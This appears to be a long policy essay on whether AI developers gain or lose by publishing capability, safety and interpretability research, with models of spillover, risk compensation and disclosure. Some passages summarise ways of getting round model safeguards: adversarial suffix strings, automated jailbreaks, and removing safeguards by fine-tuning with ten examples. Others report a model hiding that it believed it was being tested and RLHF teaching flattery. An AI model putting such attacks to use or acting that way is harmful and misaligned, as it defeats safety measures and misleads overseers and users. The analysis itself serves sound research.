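Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, used about 460 million job records to trace AI workers moving between US companies. Companies that hired from places with many AI workers were more productive. The effect was smaller than earlier studies had found for ordinary IT staff, but AI workers made up only about 0.2% of the workforce, compared with 2% for IT workers. Wang and colleagues consider the AI effect two to three times as large relative to the number of workers.

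They also concluded that the gains came mainly from hiring people out of "flat" companies, those with few layers of management, and companies that run a lot of experiments. But they measured flatness by dividing a company's total staff by its number of management levels, counting at most 12, so the measure mostly reflects size. A company with 60,000 employees and all 12 levels scores 5,000, while a start-up with 50 employees and five levels scores 10. The gains they attributed to hiring from flat companies may therefore have come from hiring from big ones.

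A company can learn from a rival's unpublished work if it can afford to hire the rival's staff. In 2025, Meta reportedly offered some AI researchers packages worth $200 million or more. A small university group can't match those offers, but it can read published papers. If leading companies publish less, the knowledge that still gets out will increasingly go to those who can pay for it.

Another route is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers need access to the stronger model, but they don't need to know how it was built. In 2023, Stanford researchers made Alpaca by training Meta's Llama on 52,000 example answers from an OpenAI model, which they collected for less than $500.

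In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale (The Next Web, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) cites an unnamed US official who said that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, and two people familiar with Chinese developers who called it one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique.

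Moonshot and DeepSeek both read papers and, if the accusations are true, distilled American models. Nobody outside these companies can say how much of their progress came from each. If most of it came from distillation, the short lag of open models is weak evidence of the value of published methods.

A product can also help rivals just by showing that something is possible. In September 2024, OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1. The company said it had used reinforcement learning but didn't explain how, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users. About four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which matched o1 on many tests. OpenAI has since said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, so DeepSeek may have moved that quickly partly by training on o1's answers, not just because o1 had shown that such a model was possible.

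### How much secrecy slows rivals

The lag of open-weight models gives a rough idea of how much a company gains by withholding a paper. The leading developers already keep most of their methods secret, and the best open models still catch up in about four months. Even if secrecy caused the whole delay, publishing everything would put open-model developers ahead by about four months at most. The gain is probably smaller, since having fewer chips also slows them down.

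That estimate has two weaknesses. It counts from the day a company releases a model, but the company may have been using the methods privately for much longer. It also relies on test scores, and a model can score well on a test without being as good at real work.

Published methods also take time to adopt. The developers in the table took four to 13 months to release models that used DeepSeek's methods, including the time needed to train and test a large model. A company about to start a training run can use a new method quickly, while one that has just finished may wait a year.

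Withholding research probably hurts weaker groups more than close rivals. A company with good researchers and plenty of chips can often work out an unpublished method from a few hints, or hire someone who knows it. A small lab may be unable to do either, especially if finding the method took hundreds of experiments. A leading company that keeps a method secret to slow its nearest competitor may therefore gain only a few months, while shutting out many researchers who were never a threat.

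### When AI agents do the reading

AI agents could make a company's ability to absorb published research depend much more on compute. A company can already have agents read new papers, adapt the methods to its own systems and test whether they work. The number of papers it can test then depends on how many agents and experiments it can afford to run.

Suppose researchers publish 1,000 plausible methods in a month, ten of them are useful, and each costs $2,000 to test. A large company could test them all for $2 million and find all ten. A small lab with $20,000 a month could test only ten. If it chose them at random, it would expect to find one useful method every ten months. If its researchers had the expertise to narrow the list to 50 without losing any useful methods, it would expect to find two a month. Expertise would still be valuable to the large company, but it would need much less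 of it.

In the 1989 model, a company raises γ by doing its own research. With good enough agents, it could raise γ by buying compute, even in a field where it had no experience. This would make premise 3 more plausible, because the companies with the most compute would get the most from each month's papers.

Agents can also help small groups. Three people who could never have reproduced a difficult paper may now be able to do it with a rented model, and open models like GLM-5 make this cheaper. Such groups gain a great deal in absolute terms, but whether they narrow the gap with large companies depends on what was limiting each side, because agents help a team short of programmers more than one short of chips.

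Two disputes from 2026 concern unpublished ideas, so they can't show who benefits from open research. At most, they show what a company with thousands of AI agents might do with a lead.

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The computer-checked proof shows that a fluid's speed in these equations can become infinite under a smooth outside force. Live Science (2026) reports in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool in the two months before, but OpenAI says his prompts could not have influenced its model.

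The two accounts have opposite implications for premise 3. If Buckmaster is right, OpenAI needed only a hint to overtake the people who had the idea, because it could spend 880,000 agent-hours following it up. Companies with that much compute would then gain a great deal from other people's papers. If OpenAI is right, its agents needed no hint, and a company that can find such results unaided has less to gain from what others publish. Either way, Buckmaster and Alpöge were still able to contribute, though Alpöge works for a company with many agents of its own. In November they released a heavily AI-assisted proof that speeds can become infinite even without an outside force, as Terence Tao (2026) describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*.

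The other dispute is about biology. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists use to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude (*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 2026). He did not allege deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

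*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The New York Times, 2026) reports Anthropic's reply that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them. If the agents found the system with little guidance, large-scale searching may be able to replace some of the expertise that led the Copenhagen team to look in the right place. If Mestre is right about the guidance, Anthropic still needed people who knew what to look for, and a company without them might have rented 950 agents and found nothing.

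## Publishing safety findings

When a company publishes a better way to train models, its rivals' products improve and it may lose customers. It can also lose customers by publishing a safety method, but it benefits if the method makes rivals' models safer. If a rival's model helps someone attack a power grid, every AI company may be harmed by new laws, worried customers or the attack itself. US nuclear operators faced the same problem after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. They set up an institute to share safety lessons because one company's accident threatened them all.

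Suppose a company finds a way to stop models from helping with cyberattacks. If it publishes the method, some safety-minded customers will go to rivals, and the company will lose $3 million. But suppose rivals' use of the method lowers the chance of an industry-wide disaster from 5% to 4%, and such a disaster would cost the company $500 million. Publishing then saves the company $5 million on average, for a net gain of $2 million.

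A company might never develop a safety method that would help the whole industry, because safety is partly a public good, which benefits people whether or not they paid for it. If a method costs $8 million to develop and saves five companies $5 million each, it saves them a total of $25 million, but no company has a financial reason to develop it alone. Publishing the method helps it spread once it exists, but doesn't fund its development.

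*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds a similar problem in a mathematical model where one company supplies a language model to several competing firms that build products on it. The supplier may invest too little in safety because it isn't fully paid for the benefits. A developer that gives its weights away earns even less from the firms that use them, so its incentive to invest in safety may be even weaker.

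Bostrom thought outsiders could fill part of this gap. A company's own staff have stronger selfish reasons to make AI effective, so outsiders may be more likely to work on safety. He also suspected that safety work benefits more than capabilities work from an outside perspective, because developers get plenty of feedback on how capable a system is but can more easily fool themselves about how safe it is.

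Even so, a general push for openness would not necessarily make AI safer. Bostrom expected safety work to be fairly open anyway, so such a push would benefit other AI research more. If researchers publish 80% of safety work and 40% of capability work, and a new norm raises both to 90%, the amount of published safety work grows by an eighth, while the amount of published capability work more than doubles.

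The alternative is to publish safety work and keep capability work private. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, a forum post, recommends this and accepts that safety methods will sometimes reveal a little about capabilities too. It argues that developing all safety methods in secret would be worse, and that openness helps attract researchers, who like to publish. How worthwhile this policy is depends on how much the published safety work reveals about capabilities.

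### How safety research improved chatbots

In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to give AI systems goals that nobody could write down as a formula. They showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which looked more like a backflip. They trained a model to predict the answers, and trained the robot to move in ways that the model scored highly. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

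Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) suits language models because a helpful answer is hard to define. OpenAI tried it on GPT-2 in 2019 and used it in 2022 to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Applying RLHF to the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

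On tasks that required sticking to a given text, InstructGPT's output also contained made-up information about half as often as GPT-3's, but it was no less biased. The same training therefore made the model safer in some ways and improved the product, and OpenAI used that training later that year to build ChatGPT.

Other companies took up the method too. Meta described its own version at length when it released Llama 2 in 2023. It had collected more than a million human comparisons, which few small firms could have afforded. That year, Stanford researchers published a simpler method called direct preference optimisation, which learns from the comparisons without a separate model to predict them. This lowered the cost of a company's safety method for everyone, including companies much richer than the university. Mistral and Meta both adopted it.

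People disagree about how much RLHF sped up commercial AI. Christiano argued in 2023 that it had made little difference to companies' profits, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. The InstructGPT results partly support his argument. Imitation alone made GPT-3's answers much more popular, though RLHF made them more popular still.

Anthropic's constitutional AI, published in December 2022, replaces some human ratings with written principles. The model drafts an answer, criticises it against one of the principles and rewrites it. Anthropic then trains the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model picks the less harmful answer from each pair, in place of human raters. Anthropic wanted to train a harmless assistant without having people label large numbers of harmful answers.

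DeepSeek used this approach for V3, according to its December 2024 technical report. It had V3 vote on the quality of answers to questions without a checkable solution, and reported that this greatly improved the model's results in subjective evaluations. So one of Anthropic's competitors adopted a safety method and valued it at least partly for making a better product.

It's unclear how much safety DeepSeek gained. In January 2025, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania used automated attacks to put 50 harmful requests to R1, which DeepSeek built on V3. R1 blocked none of them. OpenAI's o1-preview failed to block 26%, and Meta's Llama 3.1 failed to block 96%. The test shows that reading the safety literature doesn't guarantee a safe model. It doesn't show that constitutional AI failed, because R1's training after the base model differed from V3's.

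Both histories give some support to premise 4, that the best-resourced developers also gain most from safety research. The companies that profited from RLHF had large models and customers to sell them to. But OpenAI and Anthropic would have had their own methods even if they had not published them. Publication most clearly benefited companies such as Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek. Smaller groups could use the methods too. In early 2024, Hugging Face applied constitutional AI to a small Mistral model and released the code.

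### Telling safety from capability

RLHF improved safety and capability together, so it is hard to say whether it made AI safer overall. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) argues that such methods are less clearly beneficial than those that improve safety alone, because extra capability can do good or harm. For example, more accurate image classifiers also tend to be better at spotting unusual images, so a new classifier that does better at both may be no safer than its accuracy would suggest.

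In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked how common this is. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, which was a weighted mix of its results on ordinary tests such as maths and general knowledge. They chose the weights to capture as much of the variation between models as possible, which came to about 71%. They then correlated the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative figure means that more capable models tend to be less safe.

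| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives good answers in conversation | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
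| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves well in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

The first four safety tests correlated with capability at least as strongly as ordinary capability tests correlated with one another, which was 0.675 on average. A company could therefore train a bigger model and present its higher scores as safety progress, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". They criticise Google DeepMind for reporting results on part of a bias test as a safety measure, although the test's creators meant that part only to check question answering.

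It is hard to predict which tests have this problem. Of two common measures of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, because it also rewards correct answers, while the other had a correlation of only 0.20.

A high correlation between a safety measure and general capabilities may mean that models will get safer in that respect as they improve, so further research on it would be less urgent. Comparisons between models also don't show what any one training method does, because safety and capabilities can rise together across models of different sizes even if a particular method improves only one of them.

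More recent results are less clear. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined safety tests for AI agents and found a correlation of −0.45 between capability and results on misalignment among the first 21 models. With 40 models, the correlation weakened to −0.16, though the margin of error still included −0.45. Among models from the same company, the correlations averaged close to zero. Models from different companies could be similarly capable but differ in safety, so developers' choices probably matter. However, a test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) couldn't distinguish between half of the 22 models tested, because they refused every request.

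The correlations also help predict who will use a published method. If a method makes answers more accurate and more truthful, companies will adopt it unprompted because it helps them sell their models. A method that only makes a model less flattering gives rivals less of a commercial advantage, so its inventor loses little by publishing it, but rivals also have less reason to adopt it.

### When developers spend safety on performance

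A method that improves only safety might still not make AI safer, because developers may respond by taking more risks. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* compares this to seatbelts and bicycle helmets, which usually still help even though people take more risks when using them. Competition also gives AI companies an extra reason to turn safety gains into performance. The app lets users explore a model of this trade-off developed by Robert Trager and four co-authors.

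Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, write a trade-off of this kind as two equations. Each developer divides its compute between performance and safety. Its performance p and safety s are

p = B · X_p^β

s = A · X_s^α · p^(−θ)

Here X_p and X_s are the compute a developer uses for performance and safety. β and α measure how quickly each improves with more compute, and B and A measure how productive that compute is. θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it gets more capable, sometimes called the safety tax. A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of total performance. Its chance of avoiding a disaster is s/(1 + s), and a disaster caused by one developer harms them all.

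Jensen and colleagues used these equations to study the price of compute, but the equations can also show what happens when somebody publishes a safety method. Publication raises A for everyone. Suppose two identical developers have α, β and θ all equal to 0.5 and think a disaster would be as bad as winning would be good. If each starts with a 90% chance of avoiding a disaster, there is a 19% chance that at least one of them causes one.

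If a published method doubles A and nobody changes their spending, the risk falls from 19% to about 10%. But each developer then gains by cutting its safety spending by about 30% and spending about 24% more on performance. After both adjust, the risk is about 13%, so their response cancels roughly a quarter of the method's benefit.

Published capability research can also affect safety in this model. An algorithm that lets everyone do more with the same compute has the same effect as cheaper compute, which lowers safety if θ is greater than α/β and raises it if θ is smaller. In the example, α/β is 1 and θ is 0.5, so cheaper compute would make both developers safer. If θ were 1.5, it would make them less safe. Jensen and colleagues note that there is much less research on how safety improves with compute than on how performance does, so nobody knows which case is closer to the truth.

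In Trager's model, competition can cancel all the benefit of a safety breakthrough. This can't happen if developers are already getting as much performance as they can, because they can't trade the extra safety for more performance. Modeling Cooperation draws the odd conclusion that safety research may help most when companies care least about safety, since those companies are already at the performance limit. Companies that have been holding back can still take more risks. The limit might move, though, if better safety encourages researchers to develop more powerful technology.

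Total risk rises only if developers respond very strongly. Suppose a developer can release a cautious version of its system or a bold one. If its rival is cautious and there is no disaster, the cautious version has a 50% chance of winning the market and the bold one has a 70% chance. Winning is worth 100 points, losing is worth 0, and a disaster is worth −100.

| Published safety method | Cautious version | Bold version | Best choice |
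|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% risk, worth 47 | 20% risk, worth 36 | Cautious, 2% risk |
| Halves every risk | 1% risk, worth 48.5 | 10% risk, worth 53 | Bold, 10% risk |
| Cuts every risk 20-fold | 0.1% risk, worth 49.9 | 1% risk, worth 68.3 | Bold, 1% risk |

In this example, a method that halves every risk makes the world more dangerous because it makes the bold version worth releasing. Both developers face the same choice, and if both switch to the bold version, neither gains an advantage over the other. Each developer then runs less risk than it did at the start only if the method cuts risks more than tenfold.

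The jump is this large because the example offers only two versions. If developers can choose anything in between, they will usually offset a safety gain only partly, and Modeling Cooperation considers an overall rise in risk highly unlikely in practice. But *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model of two states racing to use a risky technology, finds that overall risk can rise if the states aren't yet using the riskiest versions, because making those versions safer may tempt them to start.

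Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a developer that will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety and chooses the measures that add the most safety within that limit. Suppose this developer will accept a 5% slower product, and monitoring half its traffic slows the product by 5%. A published method that halves the slowdown lets it monitor all its traffic with the same 5% slowdown, so all the benefit goes to safety. Real developers may not behave this way, and Redwood Research adds that they don't always choose safety measures by how much safety they add for the usefulness lost.

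People seem to take more risks when they are losing. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead. The players were volunteers in a simple game, so this is weak evidence of how companies with lawyers and safety teams would behave.

RLHF may be a real example of the problem. In November 2022, Meta took down the public demo of Galactica, a language model for scientists, after three days of complaints that it confidently made things up. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about two weeks later and kept it running. ChatGPT made things up too, but its training had made it polite and fairly good at refusing harmful requests, which must have made it easier to offer to millions of people. RLHF probably made each conversation safer, but people had far more of them.

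### Who can fix a published weakness

Some safety research describes a weakness without offering a solution. In computer security, researchers often publish such findings after giving the software's maker time to fix the problem. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against assuming that this practice will work for AI. Publication helps defenders only if they didn't already know about the weakness, can understand the finding, have people to look for a solution, can find one that works, and can get it to everyone who needs it.

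Software usually passes these tests because a programmer can often write a patch within weeks, and computers then install it automatically. Locks don't pass them, because they have to be replaced by hand. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from any ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks. Attacks that use AI often exploit human habits, which may be even harder to change. Criminals once used a fake voice to impersonate a company's chief executive by phone. People can't easily stop trusting familiar voices, and software that checked every call would be expensive and intrusive.

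AI companies can only partly fix some of the flaws that safety researchers publish. In July 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere showed that adding a string of odd-looking text to a harmful request could make chatbots answer it. They found the strings by analysing open-weight models, but these often worked on closed models such as ChatGPT too. They warned the companies before publishing. The companies could block the published strings, but anyone with the method could generate new ones.

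A large laboratory is well placed to use a finding like this because it has specialists, who may already have known about the weakness, and can test defences on its own models. In early 2025, Anthropic published a defence called constitutional classifiers, which are separate models that screen what users ask and what the chatbot answers. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but made the chatbot almost a quarter more expensive to run. Anthropic also had 183 people spend an estimated 3,000 hours trying to break a prototype. A company can install such a defence on its own servers and protect every customer at once.

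A small firm that runs an open-weight model on its own computer to answer customers' questions is much less likely than an AI laboratory to have known about a published weakness, so it learns more from the publication. But it has nobody who can retrain the model. It can add a free filter such as Llama Guard, which Meta released in 2023, if someone there knows the filter exists and can check that it works. The model's developer can release a safer version but can't make the firm install it, and attackers can keep testing attacks on the old one.

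The firm may also weaken its model by accident. In 2023, researchers at Princeton and other institutions found that fine-tuning a chatbot (training it further for a particular job) could damage its safeguards even when the training examples were harmless. Deliberately removing the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo took only ten examples and cost less than 20 cents.

Publishing a weakness without a remedy could help a laboratory but leave a small firm more exposed, at least for a while. One small firm's chatbot has few users and may not be able to do much harm, but thousands of firms may run the same model with the same flaw. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest delaying publication in some cases until researchers have fixed the problem in the technology itself. They also suggest preparing defensive tools and releasing those first. Ideally, a finding about an open-weight model would come with a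 tested filter that a firm without AI specialists could install.

Delaying publication gives attackers time to find the weakness themselves while small firms may remain unaware of it. The case for delay is strongest when a finding took rare expertise and a fix is on its way, and weak when an amateur could find the same thing in an afternoon.

### Findings, tests and training methods

In 2024, the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University estimated that about 2% of AI papers concerned safety and that these were cited about twice as often as AI papers in general. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, counted 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Much of the field's output must therefore come from other researchers, although these companies have far better access to the strongest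 models.

Citations don't show which developers use this research, and what a reader needs in order to benefit depends heavily on what the paper contains.

Of the kinds of research that get published, a finding takes the fewest resources to use. Anyone who has read that fine-tuning can damage safeguards knows to test a model again afterwards. Regulators, insurers and customers don't need any computing power to act on the same finding, because they can ask a supplier whether it retested its model after fine-tuning. Premise 4 is therefore least convincing for findings, provided that readers have some way to respond.

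Using published tests and testing software takes some skill but doesn't require training a model. The Cisco team chose its 50 requests from HarmBench, a public collection, and spent less than $50 in total. Britain's AI Security Institute released its testing software, Inspect, in 2024, and METR later moved its evaluations to it. Such tools help people who don't build models check the developers who do, though the developers may not welcome it.

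Tests can lose their value once they are public, because developers may train on the questions, deliberately or by accident. Tools for detecting misuse can also become less effective once they are public. Shevlane and Dafoe describe Grover, a model that writes fake news and can also detect it. When its creators used the detector to filter out the articles it recognised, the remaining ones were harder to catch. An attacker could do the same with any publicly available detector. It can therefore make sense to publish how a test works while keeping some of the questions private, or to give a detector only to the platforms that need it.

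Training methods are useful mainly to organisations that train models. A small firm will rarely apply RLHF itself, but it benefits when the developer of its model does. Premise 4 fits best here, and concentration is least worrying, because a few dozen developers can improve the safety of the models everyone else uses. However, a method that the main open-weight developers ignore will hardly reach small firms.

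If those developers all adopt the same method, they may also share its faults. Bostrom warned that openness could lead different laboratories to build similar systems with the same flaw. RLHF may have spread such a flaw on a small scale. People tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, so training on those ratings can teach a model to flatter its users, whichever company builds it.

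## Publishing interpretability tools

A university or a rival company can test ChatGPT for harmful answers without OpenAI's help, because it only needs to send text over the internet and read the replies. Interpretability researchers, however, study a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and they can record these only on a machine that holds the model's weights.

### What developers release

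Activations are hard to read, partly because a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Nick Cammarata, 2026) describes a famous neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. These researchers therefore train a second model, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few features from a very long list. Ideally each feature stands for one thing, so cat faces and cars get separate features.

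In 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for its open-weight Gemma 2 models. It estimated that training them took about 15% of the compute used to train the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. Renting chips for that much compute would cost very roughly $90,000, which is trivial for Google but more than most doctoral students can spend. Google DeepMind released a second version for the Gemma 3 models in December 2025.

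Some newer tools translate activations into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that trains two copies of the model being studied. One copy learns to describe an activation in plain English, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards them when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so the description has to carry information about it. Anthropic, where most of the team works, released the training code and trained autoencoders for popular open models.

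Anthropic's fellowship programme has also produced a simpler tool, the J++ lens, which shows which concepts a model is representing partway through its computation. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) announced the code, the trained lenses and a demonstration on Neuronpedia, a website where people can explore the inside of a model.

| What the developer publishes | Access to a model | Compute | Expertise |
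|---|---|---|---|
| Paper explaining a mechanism | None, except to check the finding | None | Enough to judge whether the finding applies elsewhere |
| Code for building a tool | Weights of any suitable model | Enough to run the model and train the tool | Enough to tell a good tool from a misleading one |
| Tool trained for one model | Weights of that model | Enough to run the model | Enough to interpret the results |
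| Online demonstration | None | None, because the host runs the model | A little |

The compute needed to use an interpretability tool depends mainly on the model being studied. Penzai's *Induction heads*, a tutorial on looking inside a seven-billion-parameter Gemma model, requires a chip with at least 24 GB of memory, which some gaming computers have. Just holding Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters in memory at one byte each would take 35 H100s, and training a natural language autoencoder on it would require two more copies of the model.

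The expertise to use interpretability tools may be harder to get than the chips to run them. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, by Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, describes two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right but had used methods too different to compare. A hospital that downloads a tool and gets a clear-looking answer has little chance of spotting such a problem.

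### Why outsiders study open models

A tool trained on one model generally doesn't work on another, because each model represents information in its own way. Anthropic could use its own method on Claude because it has Claude's weights. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Publishing those autoencoders would be risky for Anthropic because they started as copies of Claude, so it would be close to releasing Claude itself.

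Universities can apply published interpretability tools only to open models, while OpenAI or Google could also apply them to their own closed models. Even Anthropic's fellows often use open models. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used open-weight models to test whether individual neurons could replace trained tools. The neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. They also detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

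Cammarata argues that researchers have misread the evidence that individual neurons mix unrelated concepts, and that they can study most neurons directly. If so, outsiders would need sparse autoencoders much less, so releases like Gemma Scope would be less useful to them and access to model weights would matter even more.

In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, James Henry (2026) suggests partly getting around the problem by giving a smaller open model the same text as the closed one and reading the open model's activations. This could show that a conversation is heading somewhere dangerous, but not how the closed model represents the conversation internally, which is often what an auditor wants to know.

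### What H3 took from interpretability

The best-known case of interpretability research leading to capability work is H3, an alternative to the Transformer. A Transformer's attention compares each word with every earlier word, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. State space models keep a running summary instead, so doubling the length only slightly more than doubles the computation. But in 2022, state space models were clearly worse than Transformers at predicting text.

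In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used two toy tasks to look for the reason. In the first, the model reads a string of letters in which a special mark is followed by a letter such as *f*. When the mark appears again at the end, the model has to answer *f*. In the second, called associative recall, the model sees pairs such as *a 2 c 4 b 3* and has to give the number paired with *a*.

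They got the idea that these tasks matter from Anthropic researchers, who had studied "induction heads" in Transformers. An induction head looks for an earlier appearance of the current word and predicts whatever came after it. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Pemberton", for example, the head helps the model continue "Mrs" correctly the next time. The Anthropic researchers argued, from evidence they called preliminary, that such heads might account for most of a model's ability to learn from its prompt.

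Existing state space models did badly on the toy tasks, so Fu and colleagues designed H3 to solve those tasks. Suppose the text contains *a* followed by 2. One part of H3 holds the previous symbol. When that symbol is *a*, a multiplication passes the 2 to a second part, which stores it. When *a* appears again, another multiplication retrieves the 2.

The table shows accuracy on the toy tasks and then perplexity on web text, where lower is better.

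| Model | Mark task | Associative recall | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (state space) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | |

On its own, H3 closed most of the gap with the Transformer. But adding two ordinary attention layers also improved state space models. When both models had these layers, H3's lead over Gated State Spaces shrank from 3 points to 0.2, presumably because the attention layers could do the recalling. Fu and colleagues' main large models, with up to 2.7 billion parameters, were hybrids of this kind, so the insight from interpretability may have added very little to them.

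Interpretability research mainly identified the problem that H3 was designed to fix, and much of the design came from other work. Associative recall dates from a 2016 paper by Jimmy Ba, Geoffrey Hinton and others. The multiplications came from linear attention, a variant of attention that takes less compute. The fast code that made H3 practical to train drew on research into how chips move data.

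H3 didn't replace the Transformer. According to *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey of state space models, H3's fixed design gave way a year later to "selectivity", which makes what a model remembers depend on the text itself. Later versions built directly on H3's fast code. Tri Dao, one of H3's two lead authors, co-wrote the 2023 paper on Mamba, the best-known selective model. That paper again used an induction-head task as a test. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models now combine Mamba layers with some attention layers. Anthropic's finding may therefore have had a small, indirect influence on a very rich company's models. Nobody outside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can say whether their closed models use anything similar.

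Magdalena Wache's *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* (2023) treats H3 as real-world evidence for a worry that had seemed mostly theoretical. The paper on Hyena, a successor to H3, also thanks interpretability researchers. Wache doubted that either model would speed up AI much, but took the risks of publishing more seriously afterwards. One commenter replied that earlier papers had also credited interpretability but that, as far as the commenter knew, none had improved the best models. The commenter conceded that one success could have a very large effect.

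University researchers were the first to benefit from Anthropic's finding. They needed only the explanation, which they could get by reading. This fits Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone" better than it fits the idea that the best-resourced companies gain most.

### Whether to publish

H3 was one reason Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan wrote *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), the fullest discussion of the subject. They start from the premise that people who understand a system better can improve it more easily. An interpretability paper might contain an improvement, inspire one, or speed up experiments. For example, a developer who can see whether a model has learned a concept may not need a long test after every change.

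At the time, they knew of no attempt to make a network more interpretable that had also made it more capable. Stephen Casper, one of the researchers they consulted, replied that such attempts usually worsen performance. But Christopher Potts, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, points out that sustained study of attention has led to "numerous fundamental improvements", if informal analysis counts as interpretability.

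One of his examples is the attention sink. Transformers often attend heavily to the first word of a text, even when that word means nothing. In 2023, researchers at MIT, Meta and elsewhere showed that keeping the first few words in memory stops a model from breaking down on very long texts. OpenAI built a related mechanism into gpt-oss, its open-weight model of 2025. This is stronger evidence than H3 that a frontier developer can benefit from published work on how models operate. But the 2023 researchers were trying to make models more efficient, so we can infer less from it about papers written for safety.

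Hobbhahn and Chan also suspect that tools become useful for safety and capabilities at about the same rate. If so, the tools may have been harmless so far only because they are weak. In the replies to *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, one commenter compared neural networks to quantum mechanics, which doesn't divide neatly into knowledge for reactors and knowledge for bombs. The commenter doubted that anyone could tell in advance which insights would help safety more. Hobbhahn and Chan are more optimistic about that, and think a basic insight into how networks learn is riskier than a probe, which only detects something, or another example of a known mechanism.

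Another reason for caution is that most machine learning researchers care more about capabilities than safety. One reply was that the same fact is a reason to publish. Suppose 200 people work on interpretability and 20,000 on capabilities, and a published tool saves a month for everyone in the first group and for 1% of the second. Each group saves 200 months of work, which moves interpretability forward by about a month but capabilities by only about seven hours.

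This calculation assumes that the benefits are small and evenly spread. Hobbhahn and Chan expect a few findings to have most of the impact, and nobody can withdraw a finding once others have read it. A researcher who has published five minor papers without harm has therefore learned little about the danger of publishing a breakthrough. But Hobbhahn and Chan acknowledge that the breakthrough could also do an unusual amount of good.

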